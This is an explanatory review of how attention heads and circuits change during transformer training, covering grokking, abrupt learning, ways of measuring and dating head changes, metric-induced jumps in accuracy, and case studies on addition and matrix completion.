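# Sudden changes in attention heads during training, and whether jumps in validation accuracy mark the formation of circuits

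## What are attention heads, circuits and grokking?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. Most current language models are transformers, but researchers also train very small transformers, with one or two layers, on tasks that follow an exact rule, such as adding two numbers or continuing a repeated sequence. Performance on these tasks often stays flat for a long time during training and then improves quickly. At about the same time, one or more of the network's attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, may switch from a diffuse attention pattern to one that a person can interpret. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, offers ways to check whether the network acquired the mechanism behind its new ability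 when accuracy jumped.

### Inside one attention head

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113 (the count returns to 0 after 112). Given "3 5 =", for example, the network should produce 8. It represents each token and its position as a vector of 128 numbers. Every component of the network reads these vectors and adds something to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The answer comes from the vector at "=", which starts with no information about 3 or 5. Only attention can bring that information there.

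The layer has four heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at "=" by a learned matrix to produce a query, a shorter vector of 32 numbers. A second learned matrix produces a key of the same length at every position. The dot product of the query with a key, usually divided by the square root of their length, gives a score for that position. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which yields positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose the scores are 2 for "3", 2 for "5" and −4 for "=". The weights come to about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001. If all the scores were near zero, as they might be before training, each position would get a third. These weights are the head's attention pattern at "=". (The invented numbers are not far from reality in one respect: in the trained network of Nanda and colleagues, "=" gives itself between 0.1 and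 0.4 per cent of each head's attention on average.)

A third matrix turns the vector at each position into a value. The head sums the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a fourth matrix converts the sum back to 128 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at "=". The position where the network produces its answer now holds information about both operands. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, then transforms that information.

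Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole computation in two lines. Here x_i is the vector at the current position, x_j the vector at a position no later than i, and d the length of the query:

a_ij = softmax over j of ( x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d ), where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

output at i = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV, where W_OV = W_V W_O

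The four matrices act only in pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. Training can change one pair without the other. A head may put nearly all its attention on the right token while its OV circuit adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Another head may have a working OV circuit but spread its attention evenly, so that it outputs an average over all positions.

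Because of softmax, a head's attention pattern is a misleading measure of how fast its underlying matrices are changing during training. The ratio of two attention weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. With two positions, a difference that grows steadily from 0 to 4 raises the favoured position's weight from 50 to 98 per cent, and most of that rise comes early.

### What makes a set of components a circuit

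The names "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" each refer to a pair of matrices, but the word circuit otherwise means something larger. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the flows of information between them. A proposed subgraph is only a hypothesis until researchers confirm it by intervening on the network.

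One intervention tests whether the behaviour needs the circuit. Researchers ablate the components, meaning that they replace their outputs with zeros, averages or the outputs from some other input, and measure how much performance the network loses. The other intervention tests whether the circuit is enough by itself, so researchers ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues express both as fractions of the intact network's performance M:

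necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(intact)

If a network answers every question correctly, falls to 5 per cent without two of its heads, and reaches 40 per cent with those two heads alone, the necessity score is 0.95 and the sufficiency score is 0.40. The two heads matter a great deal, but other components also contribute. Such mixed results are normal. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Networks often contain redundant routes to the same answer, so a component that contributes in the intact network can look dispensable if another route still works after it is removed. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating the same number of random components for comparison, since any damage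 may hurt performance.

A readable attention pattern is much weaker evidence than either test, because it shows where the weight falls but not what the OV circuit does with the tokens there. Ferrando and colleagues point out that weights alone don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector that the OV circuit shrinks almost to nothing contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a large one. Even a large contribution has no effect on the answer if no later component uses it.

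In the modular-addition network, for example, attention weights rise and fall periodically as the two operands vary, and this pattern recurs across heads. Nanda and colleagues treat the periodicity as only suggestive evidence and use ablations to confirm their account of the algorithm. Two of the heads help combine the operands, while the other two mainly amplify the representation of the inputs, a difference that could not have been inferred from the periodicity.

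### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, introduced the phenomenon and its name. They trained two-layer transformers on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division modulo a prime, or the composition of permutations. Each element appears as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 12 and 13 are neighbours. They picked a random share of all possible equations as the training set and kept the remainder as the validation set. Validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on that remainder, thus measures whether the network can fill in the part of the table that it never saw. (Many papers, including that of Nanda and colleagues, call the same quantity test accuracy.)

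Their best-known run uses division modulo 97, with half of the 9,312 possible equations for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until step 100,000, and took close to 1,000,000 steps to become near-perfect. Grokking is this late rise in validation accuracy, long after the network has fitted the training set. The validation loss, which also penalises confident mistakes, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

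During grokking, the rise in validation accuracy looks steep when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where it comes at the far right after a long flat stretch. In plain step counts, the climb from the first signs of generalisation to near-perfect accuracy takes up to nine-tenths of the run, which is slow compared with how quickly the network memorised the training data.

The length of the delay also depends heavily on the setup. Power and colleagues trained networks on the composition of permutations of five objects. When the training set held around 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together. The famous curve comes from a million-step run without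 weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The researchers chose this setting to show how late generalisation can begin. In their comparisons, adding weight decay more than halved the data needed relative to most other interventions.

Nanda and colleagues used weight decay and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, using every training example at every step. Their networks fitted the training data quickly and generalised after around 10,000 steps in all five of the random initialisations they plot. The same networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. This seems slightly at odds with the million-step run, but the two studies differ in task, depth and other details, so they need not contradict each other. The difference is still a reason not to define grokking by any one training setup.

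Grokking is not defined in terms of attention. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical models that have no attention heads. A late jump in validation accuracy therefore does not by itself show that an attention head has changed its pattern. The two may still occur together in a given transformer, but researchers would have to check.

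### Abrupt learning in online training

In online training, every batch is freshly drawn. The network has no fixed set to memorise, and its accuracy on each new batch is measured on inputs it has not trained on, so training and validation accuracy coincide. This requires a task with very many possible inputs. There are ten billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits, but addition modulo 113 would run out of new pairs after 25 batches of 512 examples.

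A plateau followed by a sharp improvement is called abrupt learning, whether or not memorisation came first. Grokking is the special case with memorisation. Nanda and colleagues observed something close to the transition between abrupt learning without memorisation and grokking. When they gave their networks enough of the addition table, the gap between training and test loss vanished, and both fell sharply after some number of epochs (passes through the training data). This suggests that scarce data causes the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and that the abruptness needs some other explanation.

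One can plot a measure of a head alongside accuracy, such as the average weight the head gives to the token it should read, computed on saved copies of the network (checkpoints). In a grokking run, training accuracy rises early and stays at its maximum, while validation accuracy stays near chance and rises late. The head's measure may change during memorisation, in the long gap that follows, or together with validation accuracy, and one cannot predict which. In an online run, the two accuracy curves coincide, with one plateau and one rise, and the head's measure may change before, during or after that rise.

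When a head changes before validation accuracy rises, the likely reason differs between grokking and online training. During grokking, a new mechanism can grow while the network still relies on memorised answers. Those answers interfere with its predictions on unseen inputs, so validation accuracy may stay low even when much of the new mechanism is present. In online training there is no memorised training set to interfere, so if a head changes well before accuracy does, the more likely explanation is that another part of the computation is still missing. The time between the two changes, measured in one setting, therefore does not carry over to the other.

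### Two senses of "phase transition"

Papers on both settings often call the jump a phase transition or phase change, usually in a loose sense. Barez and colleagues say they use the term for qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations, without assuming that these shifts are simultaneous or discontinuous.

The strict sense of "phase transition" comes from physics, where water freezes because ice becomes the favoured state once the temperature falls below a critical value. In training, the size of the training set or the strength of weight decay might play the role of temperature, and a strict phase transition would be a change in the favoured solution at a critical value, say from memorising to generalising. To find one, researchers have to compare many runs at different settings. A jump within a single run happens over time at fixed settings, so it does not show that such a value exists.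 The permutation experiments of Power and colleagues show a steep dependence on data, which one might expect near a threshold, but a run that had not generalised when training stopped may simply have needed longer. Nanda and colleagues also write of a phase transition, but they concede that they lack a general notion of criticality that would predict when it will happen.

### Three claims that are easily run together

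Someone who sees a head's pattern sharpen just as validation accuracy climbs might report any of the following:

1. The head changes at the time of the jump.
2. The circuit forms at the time of the jump.
3. The formation of the circuit causes the jump.

To check whether a head changes when validation accuracy jumps, researchers need only a curve for each and an agreed way to date the changes. Checking whether the jump marks the formation of a circuit takes more work, because a head is usually one of several components. Its attention pattern may settle while an MLP block is still developing, or it may sharpen last, after a rougher version of the circuit already works. Researchers therefore have to date the circuit by testing its function at checkpoints during training. In the modular-addition network, such measurements place the circuit's formation well before the jump.

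Testing whether a circuit's formation causes a jump in validation accuracy requires experiments on training itself, such as blocking the circuit from forming or supplying part of it early, then checking whether the jump moves. Ablating parts of the finished network can't replace these experiments. Barez and colleagues make this point about induction heads, which continue repeated sequences: removing one from a trained model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not whether its formation produced the ability. Timing is also inconclusive, because a circuit and a jump may coincide when both depend on some third change in the network, and a circuit may cause a jump that arrives thousands of steps later, once the memorised answers no longer interfere.

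## How is a sudden change in a head measured and dated?

The date assigned to a change in a head can depend on both the measure used and the rule for dating the change, and some measures can't detect certain changes at all.

### Where the head attends

On some algorithmic tasks, the rule of the task fixes which tokens a head ought to read. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head on moving-window sums. The network reads 16 numbers and a separator, then has to produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later one is the sum, modulo 17, of two neighbouring numbers. The third output, for example, needs the second and third inputs and nothing else. Their attention progress measure is the share of all attention that falls on the pairs the task requires:

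APM = Σ over (i, j) in Ω of |A_ij| / Σ over all (i, j) of |A_ij|

A_ij is the attention from position i to token j, and Ω is the set of required pairs. The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training.

The measure uses absolute values because the network's linear attention has no softmax, so attention scores can be negative. A strongly negative score on the right token therefore counts as progress. Equal scores everywhere would give a baseline of about 0.08, because 31 of the 392 available pairs at the positions that produce the 16 outputs are required. A more serious problem is that a head could reach a perfect 1 on this measure by reading only one of the two numbers in each window, although the sum needs both.

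For induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, a common measure is induction strength. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, computed it for two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input showed two labelled images and then a third image from one of the same two classes, and the network had to give the matching label. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0, the formula is:

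induction strength = (attention from the last A to 0) − (attention from the last A to 1)

The subtraction cancels any general preference for label tokens, but it can also cancel partial learning. Early in training, Singh and colleagues' network had about 50 per cent accuracy, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five labels, because it had learned to pick one of the two labels in its context. A head that could find both labels but not choose between them would have an induction strength of zero, the same as a head that ignored both.

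*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) instead uses the ratio of attention on the target position to a baseline for other positions. An induction head counts as formed at the first checkpoint where this ratio reaches 50. In a sequence of 256 tokens, that takes an attention weight of roughly 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the baseline. Xu's written formula would cap the ratio at about 255, but the preprint reports values in the tens of millions, so the baseline was presumably the attention that other positions actually received. With that baseline, raising the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the ratio from about 25,000 to about 255,000, even though the head copies practically the same thing in both cases. Large changes in the ratio late in training may therefore reflect very little change in what the head does.

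All three measures describe the QK circuit only, not what the OV circuit copies.

### Ablation at every checkpoint

Researchers can test function more directly by removing the head at each checkpoint t and recording what the network loses:

drop at t = M(intact network at t) − M(network at t without the head)

M is accuracy or another performance score. The main weakness of measuring the drop in M when a head is removed is redundancy. In the trained network of Singh and colleagues, removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other one had almost no effect. With only the strongest second-layer head left on, the network reached 98 per cent accuracy, and with only the other seven on, it also reached about 98 per cent. For several of these heads, the drop would stay close to zero throughout training even as the head learned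 to do much of the task alone. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on removal alone. The test that keeps only one head can also be repeated across checkpoints.

Removing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect, so it also helps to remove them in groups. Xu trained a language model with 51 million parameters on simple stories, some of which contained a codeword that the model later had to recall. At step 4,000, removing the most important head lowered recall accuracy from 0.84 to 0.60, while removing a group of four lowered it to 0.15. Removing four other heads from the same layer had no such effect.

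Ablation is also hard to use for dating a circuit when the effect is measured in accuracy. Before the jump, accuracy is near chance, so ablation can barely lower it and can't reveal a circuit that exists before the behaviour does. Loss has more room to worsen, and Nanda and colleagues designed two losses for grokking, restricted and excluded loss, to get around the problem.

Checkpoint ablation can also reveal mechanisms that the network later stops using. Singh and colleagues cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, but at earlier checkpoints those heads had helped reduce the loss. A plot of induction strength in the second layer would not show this.

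### Spectral measures

The measures of attention above require the researcher to know where a head should look. Spectral measures avoid this by asking how varied the head's activity is. For the codeword task, Xu recorded each head's output at the moment of recall on 2,000 examples. This gives a matrix with 2,000 rows and 32 columns. Its singular values σ_i describe how strongly the outputs extend along each of 32 directions, and the participation ratio (PR) turns them into an effective number of directions:

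p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

PR = exp( −Σ_i p_i ln p_i )

PR is 1 if all outputs lie along one direction and 4 if they are spread equally over four directions. The maximum here is 32.

In one training run, four of the model's 128 heads had a PR of about 2 at step 400 and reached 22 to 25 between steps 800 and 1,000. No other head changed nearly as much. Xu interprets this as the heads' QK circuits becoming sensitive to content. On this reading, each of the four at first attended to some default position regardless of the text, which made its output almost constant, and later attended to the codeword wherever it occurred.

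That is plausible, but PR describes the head's output, which depends on the OV circuit as well as the attention weights. A head that already attended to the codeword would show the same rise if its OV circuit began to preserve more of the differences between codewords. Xu checked the attention weights at step 4,000, where the four heads gave the codeword 42 to 95 times as much weight as an average other position, against 2 to 18 times for the remaining heads in that layer. This supports the account of what the heads ended up doing, but dating the change in attention would require the same check at steps 400 to 1,000.

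A high PR doesn't show that a head has learned a skill, either. In Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, first-layer heads start with a PR of about 60 because their random attention takes in a little of all the input, and they fall to between 2 and 30 by the end of training. To avoid selecting these heads, Xu ranks heads by a sum over all of training, Σ max(PR − 1, 0) · Δlog(tokens). The sum favours heads that stay active for a long time, but it doesn't show when a head changed.

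The preprint is also a poor basis for deciding whether the heads or recall accuracy changed first in the codeword run, because it gives accuracy at step 800 as 0.5 in one passage and 0.98 in another. The heads had nearly finished changing by that step. If 0.5 is correct, accuracy was then only halfway up, but if 0.98 is correct, the two finished together.

### Turning a curve into a date

The simplest way to date a change is to pick a threshold and take the first step at which the curve crosses it. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer to follow chains of associations, such as from a to b and then from b to c. Muşat dated each attention path in the finished circuit to the first epoch in which its average weight exceeded 0.5.

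A head's attention weight can appear to change suddenly even when the underlying score rises steadily. Suppose a head chooses among 32 tokens, and the score of the right one rises steadily from 0 while the other 31 stay at 0. At scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, softmax gives the right token a weight of about 0.03, 0.19, 0.64 and 0.93, so nearly half of the possible weight arrives between scores of 2 and 4. The weight reaches 0.5 when the score equals ln 31, about 3.4. With 255 competing tokens, the score would have to reach ln 255, about 5.5. If the score grows by 2 every 1,000 steps and the head's formation is dated to when the weight reaches 0.5, the head forms at about step 1,700 with 32 tokens and about step 2,800 with 256, even though the QK circuits are identical.

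This sharpening affects the rest of the network because later layers receive the weighted sum, to which a token with a weight of 0.64 contributes much more than it would with a weight of 0.19. Researchers can plot the weights to see when the head became useful, and the scores to see when its matrices were learning. Softmax can't fully explain abrupt learning, because the loss also dropped suddenly in Gopalani and Hu's network, which used linear attention partly to rule out the vanishing gradients that softmax can cause.

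A fixed threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Gopalani and Hu's attention progress measure ends near 0.8, so its halfway point is about 0.4. A head that settled at 0.45 would never count as formed under a threshold of 0.5. One can instead use the halfway point between the initial and final values, but only after the run has finished.

Another option is to date the change by its steepest slope. Barez and colleagues describe this for loss curves, where a large transition produces a local peak in the derivative. They warn that most transitions are too small to appear in the overall loss, so the absence of a peak does not rule out a transition. The steepest point also depends on the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, which many grokking plots use, the slope at each step is multiplied by the step number, which moves the steepest point later. A threshold crossing falls at the same step on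 both linear and logarithmic axes.

No rule can date a change more precisely than the spacing between checkpoints allows. Muşat saved a checkpoint every 80 steps and assumed that values changed linearly between them. If a weight rises from 0.1 at step 400 to 0.9 at step 480, this assumption puts its crossing of 0.5 at step 440, but the crossing could have happened anywhere between the two checkpoints. When a head and accuracy both jump between the same two checkpoints, their order is unknown.

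Coarse checkpoints can make a group of heads look more synchronised than the data warrant. In a preprint on a 124-million-parameter language model, Xu dated each head by when its PR first crossed 15. The five induction heads crossed between steps 800 and 1,000, at step 840 on average, which Xu calls very tight. But the run has 89 checkpoints over 17,600 steps, or one every 200 steps if they are evenly spaced. With that spacing, an average of 840 would fit four heads first seen above the threshold at step 800 and one at step 1,000. Those are neighbouring checkpoints, so the true crossings could be almost simultaneous or almost 400 steps apart.

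### Averages over runs that jump at different times

Networks that differ only in their random initialisation may jump at different steps, and averaging their curves can hide the jumps. If ten runs each go from 0 to 100 per cent accuracy almost instantly, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000, and so on up to step 10,000, their mean climbs gradually, by 10 percentage points every thousand steps. After the fifth jump the mean is 50 per cent, but five runs are at 100 per cent and the other five are still at 0.

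According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some discontinuities remain when researchers use continuous metrics, including bimodal distributions across random seeds. In a bimodal distribution, runs cluster at low and high performance with few in between, so the average describes almost none of them.

Averages are even more misleading when comparing the timing of a head's change with that of the accuracy jump. If the head changes 500 steps before accuracy in half of the runs and 500 steps after it in the other half, the two mean curves could nearly overlap even though the events never coincided in any run. Researchers can avoid this by dating both events within each run and reporting the distribution of the gaps. To plot an average curve, they can first shift every run so that its accuracy jump falls at step zero.

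Averaging over heads has a similar effect. If eight heads switch one after another, their mean rises gradually. Conversely, many heads may each change gradually while the network's performance, which depends on their combined effect, changes sharply. Barez and colleagues draw this conclusion from the results of Singh and colleagues, and add that an analysis isn't wrong just because it finds only gradual change in the components.

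### Jumps that come from the metric

The accuracy curve has distortions of its own. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. They argued that the sudden appearance often comes from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the score requires all L tokens of the answer to be right, then, treating the tokens as independent:

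accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The first formula turns gradual improvement into a late, steep rise, while the second is linear in p. The following numbers are an illustration with an answer of 16 independent tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
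| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

A small test set exaggerates the effect. When accuracy per token is 0.70, accuracy on the whole answer is about 0.003, which would usually show up as zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on long answers jumped with model size, but on the same outputs, an approximately linear score based on the number of token edits needed to correct an answer improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues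 acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent, but they found that when answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicts.

The claim is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't tell researchers to give up nonlinear metrics. Exact match may well be the right score for a user, since a calculator that gets 15 out of 16 digits right is still wrong, but it is a poor score for dating an internal change.

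Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with evidence from checkpoints during training. On two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, models of three sizes scored at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, the probability of the correct answer. The threshold was less clear under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which also improved before the loss reached 2.2. They argue that this early improvement need not reflect progress on the task, and a simple calculation supports them. On a question with four options, a model that moves from complete confidence in a wrong answer to equal probabilities for all four lowers its Brier score from 2 to 0.75 without having learned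 the answer.

This result is good evidence against the claim that thresholds disappear under continuous metrics. It is weaker evidence that the change is sudden, because performance rose gradually past the threshold and Du and colleagues plotted it against loss rather than training time.

Muşat offers a different counterargument. Under simplifying assumptions about how information moves between positions, following a chain of D associations takes at least log₃(2D) layers. A chain of five needs three layers, so a two-layer network can't solve it under any metric. But this limit on depth doesn't explain why a network with enough layers improves suddenly partway through training. Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics account for some reported jumps but not others, and they consider it an open question which jumps reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

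The p^L argument applies only weakly to the small transformers discussed here. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues gives a one-token answer, so L is 1. Gopalani and Hu's task has 16 output tokens, but they average accuracy over the positions and don't require all 16 to be right. The loss, which is continuous, also falls sharply in both studies. The all-or-nothing scoring of each token could still steepen the accuracy curve, especially if the network is about equally close to the right answer on most inputs and starts getting them right at about the same time. Plotting the probability of the correct answer would show whether this happens. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues as a reason to look for transitions in continuous internal measures instead of accuracy.

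### Measures built from the finished network

Internal measures involve a circularity. Researchers typically identify the mechanism in the final network, define a measure of it, and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. The measure is almost certain to rise over training, because the network starts with random weights and ends with the mechanism that the researchers chose to measure, so only the shape and timing of the rise are informative.

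Muşat's attention paths, for example, come from the circuit found in the trained network, and the dates come from a single run. The circuit was also incomplete, since the network's error rose from 0.031 to 0.045 when Muşat ablated everything outside it. Gopalani and Hu's required pairs are less affected by this problem because they are derived from the task, but a network that solved the task another way would score badly on them. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. A measure based on the final heads would then date when those heads took over the algorithm, rather than when the circuit first appeared.

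Spectral measures reduce the circularity but do not remove it. Xu found the four codeword heads without using the answers to the task, but looked for large changes in PR between steps 200 and 1,000, when accuracy was known to rise. The heads therefore changed at about the time of the jump partly because of how Xu selected them. The fact that only four heads stood out so clearly is still informative.

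A useful control is to apply the same measure to heads outside the proposed circuit and to targets that shouldn't matter. Xu calculated selectivity towards 500 random positions in each model to find how high the ratio gets by chance. For ablations, the random comparison heads should come from the same layers, and one random set may not be enough. In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, accuracy on an induction test was 4 per cent. Removing one random set of heads raised it to 36 per cent, for reasons Xu couldn't identify, while removing eight other random sets gave results from under 1 to 28 per cent. Xu recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

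New training runs provide a stronger check, but researchers can't reuse the same head numbers, because the spectral measure picked out a different set of heads in each of six runs of the codeword model. They have to reuse the rule for selecting heads and the threshold for dating them. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. In a prospective test, researchers would fix the measure, the selection rule and the threshold on one set of runs, then date the heads in new runs before anyone looks at their accuracy curves.

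## What happens in the heads when accuracy jumps on an algorithmic task?

Researchers have seen attention heads change their patterns around the time of a sharp improvement in small networks trained on four different tasks: adding numbers, filling gaps in a matrix, following chains of associations, and inferring a rule from examples. None of these studies reports grokking. They differ considerably in how precisely they time the change and in whether the researchers intervened on the heads or only observed them.

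### Pairing the digits of a sum

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained networks to add two numbers with a total below 1,000. Each input has ten tokens: three digits, a plus sign, three more digits and three equals signs. The network produces all three digits of the answer at once, one at each equals sign. The training data consisted of 30 per cent of the 500,500 possible sums. The smallest networks had one layer with two heads.

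In all six runs of these one-layer networks, loss and accuracy improved suddenly partway through training, and the attention patterns changed to what Kruthoff calls a staircase. The two heads can switch at different times. In the sum 347 + 285, the first equals sign has to attend to 3 and 2, the second to 4 and 8, and the third to 7 and 5. The two digits are always seven and three places back, so on a grid with one row for each attending position, the large weights move one column to the right with every row, forming the staircase.

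Suppose a head at the third equals sign gives 7 and 5 a weight of 0.5 each. The head adds the value vectors for the two digits and halves the sum. The MLP must then turn the result into a 2. This is not trivial, because 8 and 4 also require a 2, but their value vectors have a different sum.

In 347 + 285, the second equals sign receives 4 and 8, which make 12, but the correct digit is 3 because 7 + 5 carries a one. In 341 + 285, it receives the same 4 and 8, but the correct digit is 2. A one-layer network that reads only the paired digits has the same information in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. If it ignored carries altogether, it would always get the last digit right, each of the other two about 55 per cent of the time, and the whole answer about a third of the time. Consistent with this, none of the one-layer networks reached perfect accuracy. After the attention step,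 their internal vectors grouped by whether a pair of digits summed to at least 10, but never by whether a one had to be carried in.

Kruthoff calls the change a non-grokking transition and says that the QK circuit drives it. The runs directly show only that the two changes coincided, and the published timing is coarse. The paper shows attention patterns at epochs 50, 200 and 400. Kruthoff reports checking that the change is sudden but doesn't say at which epoch it happens. At roughly 147 updates per epoch, the first two snapshots are about 22,000 updates apart. The overall size of the weights also bounced during the transition, so the attention pattern wasn't the only thing changing. The MLP might have learned to use the combined digits at the same time, or slightly later.

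One way to separate these possibilities is to put the later attention pattern into the earlier network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes this test for language models. The researchers record a head's attention pattern on a text after an ability has appeared, force the same head in an earlier checkpoint to use it, and measure how the probability of the correct continuation changes. In the addition network, an immediate gain in accuracy would mean that the rest of the network was ready and only the pattern was missing. Kruthoff neither ran such a test nor ablated the heads of the one-layer networks.

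Kruthoff ran the ablations on the two-layer networks, which have no comparable transition. They develop the staircase early and all reach perfect accuracy. Their first layer combines 7 and 5 at the positions of those digits, and a head in the second layer can then move the result to the second equals sign, where it determines the carry. When Kruthoff removed the more important second-layer head, digits that needed a carried one stayed correct, but many of those that didn't came out one too high. Removing the final MLP had the opposite effect. In sums where only the middle digits reached 10, the first digit of the answer was right 14 per cent of the time and otherwise one too low.

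Kruthoff repeated the MLP ablation after every epoch of training in one two-layer network. The MLP began to specialise in carrying the one at a kink in the test loss, and it specialised further over hundreds of epochs while the loss fell at a steady exponential rate. So in these networks the staircase appears early, but the full addition circuit takes much longer to finish forming.

The staircase also appears in other networks. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) shows a double staircase in one-layer, three-head networks that add numbers of 5, 10 or 15 digits. The three heads attend to different tokens at each position. Gopalani and Hu, who studied moving-window sums, also trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits and again found a plateau followed by a sharp improvement. During the plateau, the network had already learned the leading digit of the answer, which only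 shows whether the total exceeds 9,999. By the end of training, it attended to the relevant digits and, more weakly, to the digits before them.

### From copying a matrix to completing it

It is easier to see what the heads contribute in matrix completion than in addition. Part of the matrix completion output needs no attention, whereas an addition network must combine tokens to compute a sum.

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a network with four layers of eight heads on 7 × 7 matrices in which about 30 per cent of the entries were hidden. The network had to output the complete matrix, which is possible because the matrices have rank 2, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. In the simpler case of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is 0.2, 0.4 and the second is 0.3, ?, the second row must be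 1.5 times the first, so the missing entry is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.6. The calculation uses one entry from the same row, one from the same column, and the entry where the other row and column meet. Rank 2 requires more entries but uses the same kind of relation.

Training was online, with 256 new matrices at each step. The loss, mean squared error, plateaued until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply. Because mean squared error is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this sudden change.

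On the plateau, the network copied the visible entries and output 0 for the hidden ones. Each entry is the sum of two products of numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each product has a variance of 1/9, so answering 0 every time gives an average squared error of 2/9, or about 0.222. The measured error on hidden entries was 0.2236, which confirms that the network was answering 0. When Gopalani and colleagues replaced the symbol for a hidden entry with the token for 0.44, the network output a value very close to 0.44. It was still copying in this way at step 14,000, shortly before the drop.

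By the end of training, at step 50,000, many heads had readable patterns. Some read the row of the entry in question, some read its column, and some in the last layer read the entry itself. Several ignored hidden entries and read only visible ones. To find out when the heads mattered, Gopalani and colleagues intervened on the network at step 4,000 and at the end:

| Network | Error on hidden entries | Error on visible entries |
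|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000, intact | 0.2236 | 0.00034 |
| Step 4,000, all heads forced to attend uniformly | 0.2236 | 0.00032 |
| Step 4,000, with the final query, key and value matrices | 0.2246 | 0.005 |
| Step 50,000, intact | 0.0128 | 0.00009 |
| Step 50,000, all heads forced to attend uniformly | 0.2183 | 0.0037 |

Replacing the learned attention patterns with uniform attention made no difference to the hidden entries at step 4,000, but at step 50,000 it raised the error back to roughly its plateau value. The later network therefore relies on its attention patterns to complete the matrix, while the earlier one did not use them for anything important.

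Forcing a head to attend uniformly may harm a network just because it produces unusual internal vectors. To avoid this problem, Gopalani and colleagues ran the final network on a matrix X, stored the outputs of its heads, and inserted them while the network processed −X. On the hidden entries, the network then gave the answers for X rather than −X, with an error of 0.014. The inserted vectors were ones the network normally produces, so the heads must carry the information that determines the hidden entries.

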